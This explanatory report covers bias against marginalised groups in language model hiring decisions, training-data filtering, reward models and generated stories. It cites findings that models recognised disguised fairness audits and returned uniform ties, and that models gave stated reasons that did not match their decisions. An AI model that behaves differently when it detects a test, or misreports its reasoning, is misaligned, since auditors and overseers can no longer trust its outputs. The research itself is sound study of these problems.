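# Marginalised Groups in Language Model Outputs, and Whether Automated Decisions Reinforce Existing Power

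## How a group's identity can affect a language model's decision

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A request to rate a job applicant from 1 to 5 is also text, so the same program that drafts emails can sort applications, summarise a patient's notes or recommend a loan, and organisations now use it for such work. Its answers may depend on a person's race, sex, disability, age, caste or way of speaking, even when these are irrelevant to the task.

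Whether a model treats groups differently is a separate question from whether it adds to the power of those who already have it. A model could favour a group that employers have long turned away, as many current models do in simulated hiring. A system could also apply the same rule to everyone and still leave a poor group poorer, because the rule rewards things that the group has had less chance to get.

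A marginalised group is one with less social, economic or political power than others in its society. Which groups are marginalised depends on the place. American hiring studies mostly look at Black, female and disabled applicants, while *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study conducted in India, also tested surnames that signal caste. A dominant group is one whose speech, norms and circumstances a society treats as the default. For example, *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that people hear some varieties of a language as standard and others as incorrect or uneducated, and that beliefs about a variety often turn into beliefs about its speakers. One person can belong to both a marginalised group and a dominant one, as a white man who uses a wheelchair does.

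### Two stages of training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which developers have not yet trained to be helpful or fair. It tends to continue text the way the documents in the collection do. If nurses in the collection are usually women, for example, a base model will tend to write "she" after "the nurse" because that prediction is usually right.

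Post-training makes the base model usable for a firm. Developers train it further on smaller, selected datasets of instructions with good answers, and of paired answers to the same prompt, marked to show which one a human judge preferred. Some papers call this whole process alignment. The judges can be a small group. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one public preference dataset. They argue that such data carry the annotators' own norms of professionalism, risk and proper behaviour into the model.

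Post-training strongly affects a language model's decisions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave the same hiring task to base models and post-trained ones. The base models' choices had almost nothing to do with the candidates' qualifications, while each qualification weighed three to six times as much in the post-trained models. Training that makes a model more responsive to what is in a résumé may also make it more responsive to the parts that should not count, so we can't safely assume that bias comes from web text and that post-training only removes it.

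### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies to be a payroll clerk at a firm that uses a language model to screen applicants. Her application takes five forms: the file she sends, a summary, a score, a shortlisting decision, and whatever a human recruiter finally reads. Her group identity can affect each of them.

An applicant's file contains identity cues, meaning anything in the text that signals a person's group. An explicit cue states the group, as when she ticks a box to report a disability. An implicit cue suggests it, such as her name, dialect in her cover letter, or a line about chairing a Black accountants' network. Deleting the name is of limited help. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that ethnocultural background can still be recovered from résumés without names, but cautions that this alone does not establish any effect on hiring decisions.

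Screening tools then summarise each applicant's skills and employment history. Later steps use this summary, so they miss anything it omits. If a cue about identity changes the wording, so that two years spent caring for a parent become "family responsibilities" for one applicant and "an unexplained gap" for another, the second applicant is at a disadvantage before scoring begins.

A model's assessment of a candidate depends on how the firm asks for it. Roy and colleagues compared six formats: a yes or no, a grade, a number, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Numbers generally separated better-qualified candidates from less-qualified ones more reliably than pass or fail. When the model chose between two résumés, their order changed which one it picked. A cue to a candidate's group can probably influence the decision most when a requirement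 is vague. The model can check a résumé for "three years of payroll experience", but it has to judge "professional manner" by whatever norms it has absorbed.

When a firm uses a cutoff score to shortlist applicants, a small difference in score can decide who gets through. Suppose the cutoff is 80 out of 100 and some cue lowers the score of every applicant in a group by two points. Those who would otherwise have scored 80 or 81 miss the shortlist, while the result doesn't change for those who would have scored 60 or 95.

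A recruiter then reads the applications that remain after screening. The recruiter may have full authority over the decision, but Roy and colleagues observe that the screening has already influenced which applications get attention and how the candidates appear. They cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. The recruiter also cannot rely on the model's stated reasons to detect the bias, since Roy and colleagues found that these reasons often did not match its decisions.

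### Kinds of harm, and the legal terms

The payroll applicant could suffer two kinds of harm. A summary that describes her by a stereotype does representational harm, which occurs when a text or system stereotypes a group, demeans it, treats its members as all alike or leaves it out. If she loses the interview because of her group, that is allocational harm, in which a group gets less of something such as jobs, care or money.

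Representational harm may lead to allocational harm, but researchers have to show that it does, and the older literature is weak on this point. Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, while only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Many of the others measured stereotypes and speculated about the effect on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues insist that representational harm is worth studying for its own sake, but it is not evidence about who gets hired.

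American law distinguishes instead between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had a significant relation to doing the job well.

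Unequal results alone do not decide a disparate-impact case. If the complainant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that does less harm. If the payroll clerk received a lower score because of her name, that would be a disparate-treatment issue. A rule that rejects anyone with a career gap of more than a year, and so rejects more women than men, would be a disparate-impact issue even if the model received no names.

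### The correspondence audit

Real applicants differ in many ways, so a gap between groups in a firm's hiring records could have many causes. A correspondence audit avoids this problem by using fictitious applicants. The researcher writes one application, makes copies that differ only in an identity cue, submits them all and compares the decisions.

The method comes from labour economics, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. In the most famous study, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented applications to real job postings, some under distinctively White names and some under distinctively Black ones, and counted the callbacks. When a language model takes the employer's place, researchers can run the same test cheaply and on a very large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real job postings and four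 pairs of invented candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 Black–White pairs.

Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in a block near the top of the résumé, rather than relying on names. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of the three. They then had each model choose between two candidates with different qualifications, 70,800 times. Because the researchers knew every candidate's exact qualifications, they could work out how much weight a model gave to a year of education and how much to the word "female". The method is somewhat less realistic, since few people state their race at the top of a résumé.

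An audit isolates the effect of the cue. If the copies are otherwise identical and there are enough of them to rule out chance, the cue caused the difference in decisions. But a name suggests social class as well as race, so a difference between names may not be due to race alone. A finding about names also may not carry over to dialect or to an explicit statement of identity.

The design of a test can also obscure the effect it is meant to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and emergency triage. When they placed one application side by side under four names, the models returned a tie every time. The models also returned a tie every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what these hobby and neighbourhood requests were for, the models described a test of fairness or bias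 in 89% of their answers. Ties between otherwise identical applications do not show what a model would do with two real applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their fairness test by mixing applications of varying quality and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. Only 2% of the models' free answers then described a fairness test. To check their method, the researchers also planted disparities of known size in some of the data. The method estimated a large disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect the smallest one. No demographic difference remained significant after statistical correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more, so an audit that does not shuffle the order of candidates can confuse the effect of position with a demographic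 effect.

Even a well-built audit is a simulation. The researcher's prompt differs from the firm's, there is usually no summary step or cutoff, and no recruiter reads the result. Vohra and Ravikiran say of their study that "nothing here certifies fairness or unfairness in any deployed system", and the same is true of all such audits. A correspondence audit also holds everything but the cue constant, so it tests for something close to disparate treatment. It will miss the career-gap rule because both copies of the résumé have the same gap. Finding disparate impact requires the selection rates of real applicants.

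### Measuring the difference

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. Suppose a firm shortlists 40 of 100 applicants from a marginalised group and 50 of 100 from a dominant group. Dividing one rate by the other gives the selection-rate ratio:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

The marginalised group's applicants succeed four-fifths as often, or 20% less often. Some papers report the natural logarithm of this ratio instead:

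ln(0.8) ≈ −0.22

On the log scale, zero means equal rates and a negative value means that the marginalised group does worse. Swapping the two groups changes only the sign, so a ratio of 0.8 becomes −0.22 and its inverse, 1.25, becomes +0.22. Raising *e* to the log ratio and subtracting one gives the percentage difference. Wang and colleagues calculate their log ratios from choices between two candidates, so −0.22 means that the model picks the marginalised-group candidate four times for every five times it picks an otherwise equal rival.

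The ratio doesn't show how common success is. Success rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8, as do rates of 4% and 5%, but the lower rate means ten fewer successful applicants per hundred in the first case and only one fewer in the second.

In 1978, four US federal bodies adopted a rule of thumb for this ratio, the four-fifths rule, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The firm in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the rule would not flag it. If the firm had shortlisted 39 people instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule would flag it. The gap is much larger in the worked example in EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on AI hiring tools, where 12 of 40 Black applicants and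 48 of 80 White applicants pass an algorithmically scored test, for a ratio of 0.5.

That guidance calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the regulation (EEOC, 2024) has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. In the example, with 100 applicants in each group, a gap of ten points or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the firm favoured neither group. With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.8, but a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. A model that screens thousands of applicants can therefore pass the four-fifths test with a disparity that is almost certainly not due to chance.

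The rule's official standing is now in doubt. Justice Department lawyers concluded in a 9 June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. But disparate-impact liability does not depend on the guidelines, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond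 the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates.

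## The claim that training text over-represents dominant groups

A language model learns from text that people chose to write, post and keep, so the mix of writers could shape what it learns. The best-known statement of this worry is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings likely words together without access to their meaning. Much of the paper is about the problems with building ever larger models, but a few pages discuss web text. The paper concludes that, from the time people post text to the time developers filter it, "current practice privileges the hegemonic viewpoint", meaning the outlook of a society's dominant groups.

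### The argument in steps

The argument starts with internet access, which is better among young people and in rich countries, so these groups write more of the web. The choice of websites can narrow the pool of writers further. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors are women or girls.

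Bender and colleagues cite an ethnographic study which found that Twitter suspended some people who had received death threats, while the senders kept their accounts. If people leave a site after such treatment, a larger share of its text comes from those who stay. Some who leave set up their own forums and blogs, but a crawler, the program that collects web pages by following links, is less likely to reach a blog that few other sites link to. The paper's example is a community of older people who blog about age discrimination.

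Developers then filter what the crawler collects. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. Google's C4, a cleaned copy of one web crawl, leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay men use the word "twink" among themselves.

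If this is right, a larger corpus is not necessarily more diverse. Suppose one page in a thousand comes from some group. In a crawl ten times as large, the share will still be one in a thousand, because the extra pages have passed through the same steps. The model will see ten times as many of the group's pages, which may help it learn their dialect, but those pages will have no more influence relative to the rest.

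Bender and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the population. They give no figures comparing the two. They cite a count of 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data, but that count doesn't measure how common such views are in the population.

Their last point is that social movements change how people describe events, but a model trained on text up to some date keeps the older descriptions, which the paper calls "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors wrote about shootings of Black people more fully and sooner after the event, and went back to write up earlier cases. A model trained before then would have missed much of this. A movement that the press ignores may be missing from the training text whatever its cutoff date.

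Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated the age of a million pages in C4 from the date the Internet Archive first recorded each one. About 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, and some were ten years older. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it contains nothing about the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in May 2020. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. That doubt is less justified now that developers release new models often and many chatbots can search the web. But a new corpus still includes years of old pages, which can outnumber those that use newer language.

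### How word statistics carry associations

Models learn more than grammar from their training text, which makes over-representation matter more. Early evidence of this came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used embeddings trained on Google News articles to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." and got "homemaker". Professional journalists had written most of that text, so the association did not depend on abusive forums.

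An association score puts a number on this. Take a word's average similarity to a set of male words, such as "he" and "man", and subtract its average similarity to a set of female words. With invented figures for "engineer":

0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16

A positive score means that "engineer" is closer to the male words, and a score of zero means no difference. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues used similar scores to compare sets of words. They found that words for flowers were closer to pleasant words than words for insects were, as were names common among White Americans compared with names common among Black Americans. Some of the names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

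Dodge and colleagues looked for a similar link between C4 and a question-answering model built on a model trained on that corpus. They asked it 294,000 questions that made it choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources matters. But this is a correlation, and the researchers say they have not shown that the text caused the answers.

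### Who writes the crawled web

Measurements support the claim as it applies to geography. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of the 175,000 C4 pages they checked were hosted in the United States. India has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations but hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. These figures probably overstate the gap, because a Nigerian newspaper can host its site on an American server.

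In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied who writes web text more directly, by collecting the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. Most of the sites they could locate were American or British. About three-quarters belonged to organisations rather than individuals. The website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive. So a good deal of web text reflects the outlook of companies describing their own business, which the argument based on who uses Reddit and Wikipedia does not account for.

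The amount of text missing because hostile sites drove people away is much harder to measure. An audit can count only what somebody posted and a crawler found, so the evidence for this step is still mostly ethnographic.

### What the filters remove

Filters are easier to test, because researchers can run them on text and count what they remove. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, and used a classifier to guess each document's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, compared with 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

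In a large sample of the removed documents, only 31% fell into topics that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed, but when the researchers read samples of them, they judged only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern for transgender people. It tested four pre-training filters on sentences from the web, along with three guardrails, which are models that check text for harm while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words of the kind used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails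 also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often. A list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs flagged them slightly less often, at 3.5% against 5.7%. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, but there were only two annotators, both linguistics students, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

GPT-3's quality filter scores text by its resemblance to approved sources rather than by checking for bad words. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores.

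The individual effects were modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the filter was not a guide to accuracy either.

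Lucy and colleagues also found that a page's subject affected filtering more than where it came from. One widely used set of hand-written rules removed 31% of pages from eastern Asia and 26% from northern Europe, but it removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. Filtering by subject can still disadvantage a group if its members write more about subjects that filters remove more often. This process is less direct than the one Bender and colleagues describe, and an audit that looked only at where authors live could easily miss it.

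### How much African American English is left

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that African American English (AAE) makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. The figures come from Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), who ran a dialect classifier over 12 open corpora in *Data Caricatures*.

| Corpus | Documents | Classified as AAE | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
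| The Pile | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |

These counts support the claim that size doesn't guarantee diversity. FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only text that looked educational, has about 13 times as many documents as the Pile but only a seventh as many AAE documents. (FineWeb-Edu falls outside the quoted range because Deas and colleagues treat it as a baseline.) RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, has the highest share of AAE, at 0.18%. Of the 16 automated filters Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than mainstream American English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as standard. But filters explain only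 part of the low share, since C4 would still be only 0.11% AAE without its blocklist.

The classifier makes many mistakes. Three native AAE speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents it had picked out and found AAE features in only 23% to 45% of them, with the lowest proportion among the documents the classifier was most confident about. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAE in C4 may therefore be even lower, although the check did not cover AAE that the classifier had missed.

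The share of AAE also doesn't measure how much of the text is by Black authors, since many of them write in mainstream English. Even a fair sample of written English would contain less AAE than people speak, so Deas and colleagues use too high a benchmark when they call AAE under-represented by comparison with the US population.

The annotators also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features probably didn't come from native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from corporate social media accounts imitating AAE to sell things.

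Base models predict African American English (AAE) less accurately than mainstream English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in both dialects. Prediction error was higher in AAE by an average of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, which means that a model gave each correct next piece of AAE text roughly 57% of the probability it gave in mainstream English. We would expect such a gap if the models had seen little AAE in training, but Yang did not train any models and so could not test the cause.

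### Reward models and AAE

Post-training could correct such a gap or add to it. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences so that it can score answers, and then train the main model to produce answers that score well. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE and checked whether each reward model still gave the better answer the higher score.

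Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, the prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was in AAE.

All 17 reward models also scored the translated AAE answers lower than the originals, but this result is less secure. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Clumsy translation may therefore explain part of the lower scores for the translated answers. However, the human texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

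The reward models also favoured mainstream English answers to AAE prompts. Some AAE speakers may not object to this, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable than one that didn't.

Yang found that ten other reward models tended to score mainstream English higher on algorithm problems and African American English (AAE) slightly higher on logic and planning problems. In one family of reward models, the preference reversed after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. So there is better evidence for the loss of accuracy on AAE than for the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower.

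### Whose opinions models reflect

Early evidence on opinions, as opposed to dialect, does not fit the 2021 argument neatly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, well-off and well-educated people. Those models are now obsolete, but the result suggests that a dominant group's opinions can enter a model after pre-training.

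A later study suggests that both the training text and the developer influence a model's output. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe prominent figures from recent world history and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings of a person could differ between the same model's Chinese and English descriptions, and ratings also differed between Western and non-Western models.

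### Can post-training outweigh the corpus?

A good reply to the argument from training text is that firms screen applicants with post-trained models, and post-training can change or even reverse what models learned from the corpus. Many current models favour Black and female names in simulated hiring, whereas one would expect models shaped by web text alone to favour White men. Wang and colleagues also found that race, gender and disability influenced hiring choices more after post-training. Post-training doesn't always help marginalised groups, as several studies still find a penalty for disabled applicants.

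But post-training may affect stated identities more than implied ones. Haq and Saldías describe earlier research in which models trained with human feedback portrayed Black people favourably when the prompt named their race, but still attached negative associations to AAE. A developer who tested only prompts that named a race would think the bias was gone.

The corpus may also shape post-training. In *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on different base models favoured different values even when the preference data were identical. If that holds generally, developers can't assume that post-training removes the biases a model learned in pretraining.

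Even if post-training outweighed the corpus, marginalised groups would not necessarily have more say. Ziems and colleagues note that project managers and clients often decide which values data labellers apply. Influence would then shift from the people who write most of the web to those who commission the data.

To settle the question, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect at a time. C4 is a convenient starting point because it exists with and without its blocklist. They could train one base model on each version, give both the same post-training, and then repeat this with different preference data. Differences between the two models that persisted after both kinds of post-training would support Bender and colleagues, while results that changed mainly with the preference data would support the reply. The blocklist alters AAE's share only slightly, so a stronger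 test would also add a large amount of genuine AAE.

The answer could well differ between abilities and attitudes. A model probably needs to train on a lot of AAE to understand it well, whereas a fairly small amount of post-training might change how it treats an applicant whose form lists their race as Black. The experiment would need to measure abilities and attitudes separately and test both implicit and explicit cues.

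## Who appears in generated stories, and in what role

People who ask a chatbot for a short story usually describe the characters briefly or not at all. The model fills in the characters' names, ages, jobs and troubles, so researchers can collect a large batch of stories and count who appears and in what role. Fiction is also a common use of chatbots. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which creative writing, including role play, made up 21% of interactions, more than any other use. A story doesn't give anyone a job or a loan, so any harm it does is in the first place representational.

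### Half a million stories from 2023

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the figures are historical, but later studies have reused the method and the stories.

Earlier tests usually named a group in the prompt, for example by asking a model to complete "The Black woman works as a...". Shieh and colleagues left race and gender out of their prompts. Each prompt asked for a story of at most 100 words about an American in one of 50 everyday situations at school, at work or in a relationship. Every situation had two versions. In the power-neutral version, a student excels in science class, or two partners go on a date. In the power-laden version, one character depends on the other; for example, a star student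 mentors a struggling one, or one partner pays the bill. They ran each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times on each model.

The stories rarely state anyone's race, so the researchers estimated it from first names. They extracted the names with a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, which had about 98% precision on a hand-checked sample. They then looked up each name among 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. About 87% of voters called Juan are Hispanic, so each Juan in a story counts as 0.87 of a Latino character and 0.13 of a character from other groups. The voter file has no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia biographies.

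For the power-neutral stories, Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. They called the result the representation ratio. GPT-3.5's classroom stories had the lowest share of White characters in the study, at 71.0%, while 58.9% of Americans are White and not Hispanic:

0.710 / 0.589 ≈ 1.2

Even in this batch, White characters were about 20% more common than in the population. Their median ratio across the five models was 1.25 in classroom stories and 1.34 in workplace stories. The medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. The lowest figure, for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work, is less certain than the others because the census had no such category and the study used Wikipedia biographies as the benchmark instead. Women were slightly over-represented, at 1.07, but couples of two women had a ratio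 of 0.28.

### Star students and struggling students

The power-laden stories need a different measure. The subordination ratio is a group's share of the subordinate characters, such as struggling students and patients, divided by its share of the dominant ones, such as star students and doctors. A ratio of 1 means that the group fills both roles equally often. The same calculation works for a single name. These are the counts for some common names in the classroom stories, with all five models combined:

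| Name | Excels (neutral story) | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

In the generated stories, the name Maria was rare except among failing students, where it was more than twice as common as Sarah. Amari, a mostly Black name, was given to star students more often than to failing ones, but all of those star students came from PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly.

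The most quoted figure from the study is also about Juan. In a 2025 summary of the work, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues report that Claude cast "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Claude 2.0 wrote 50,000 power-laden stories, each with one dominant and one subordinate character, so the subordination ratio for the name is:

(1,380 / 50,000) / (1 / 50,000) = 1,380

The summary's wording is slightly inaccurate because the two counts in the full study combine classroom, workplace and relationship stories, so some of these Juans were probably patients, new employees or friends who needed money. The ratio is also fragile because only one Juan had the dominant role, and a second would have halved it to 690. The classroom figure of 184 is based on more cases and is still very large.

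### Are names good enough evidence?

First names indicate race only roughly. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among White Americans, and a reader may well imagine a character named Sarah as Black. The models also used only 2,928 different first names for 612,181 characters. Some of the apparent omission may therefore come from models reusing a few popular names, most of which are associated with White people.

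This objection weakens the representation ratios more than the subordination ratios. Any error in the estimated share of Marias who are Latina applies equally to star students and struggling ones, so it can't explain why the name was 37 times as common among struggling students as among star students. The name might still suggest a recent immigrant or a poorer family as well as an ethnicity. The method barely works for Native Americans, because the stories contained almost no distinctively Native names. A keyword search found 109 stories that used the term "Native American".

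The roles also don't simply mirror American workplaces. More than a third of American software developers are Asian, according to labour statistics in the study. Yet Priya, the most common distinctively Asian woman's name, appeared 490 times as the subordinate character in workplace stories and never as the dominant one.

One weakness of the prompts is that they describe the star student as American but not the struggling one, so a model that associates "American" with White people would tend to give the star a White name. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this explanation for nationality. They first searched the 2023 stories for words such as "Mexican" and "Nigerian", so they did not have to guess from names. The subordinate character had a foreign nationality or ancestry in 8,919 of the power-laden stories, and the dominant character had one in 145, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italians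 made up 42% of the dominant cases, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No dominant character had a link to an African country.

Nguyen and colleagues then had a newer model, GPT-4.1 Nano, write 292,500 power-laden stories in which the dominant character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 of the stories had a foreign character, always in the subordinate role. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of these, and the next highest country, the Netherlands, produced six. If models merely favoured whatever country the prompt mentioned, a star student from Kenya would meet struggling foreigners about as often as an American one does.

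### Stereotypes without insults

A story collection could match the census and still stereotype people. Women had slightly more than their share of the power-neutral characters in the 2023 stories, but in power-laden workplace stories they tended to get the subordinate role. In one of Claude's stories, Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, is tutored by her classmate John in Spanish, her native language. Balancing the roles wouldn't prevent stereotyping either. Of the 19 cases in which a Native American character had the dominant role, 18 involved teaching an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers.

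Judgements like these depend on the reader. Two of the researchers classified 24 stories by stereotype and at first agreed on 75% of them. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) offers a way to find patterns in wording without deciding beforehand what counts as a stereotype. The name comes from linguistics, where a category is marked if speakers tend to mention it and unmarked if they take it for granted. For example, American texts often mention a person's race only when the person isn't White.

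Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They then looked for words that separated each marked group from the unmarked defaults, White people and men. Suppose "strength" makes up 6 of every 1,000 words about Black women and 1 of every 1,000 words about White people. The log-odds ratio for the word is:

ln[(6 / 994) / (1 / 999)] ≈ 1.8

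The method adjusts these ratios for rare words, whose counts vary a lot by chance, and keeps only the statistically significant ones. A word counts as marking Black women only if it distinguishes them from both White people and men.

Counting words from a ready-made list of stereotypes can mislead, as Cheng and colleagues show. By that measure, the models' descriptions of Black and White people contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. But the models used only the pleasant words on the list of Black stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "violent" or "lazy", so a developer who checked only for hostile language would have found nothing wrong. GPT-3.5 even used more words from the list of Black stereotypes for White people than for Black people. The list also missed phrases such as "strong Black women", which GPT-4 put into a Black woman's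 description of her own hair.

Descriptions of a group can also be too similar. Psychologists have found that people tend to see dominant groups as more varied than subordinate ones. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) looked for the same tendency in ChatGPT. The researchers had it write texts about people of different races and genders, then compared the texts within each group. Texts about subordinate groups resembled each other more than those about dominant groups. Each text might be accurate and kind by itself, so someone has to compare many of them to see the problem.

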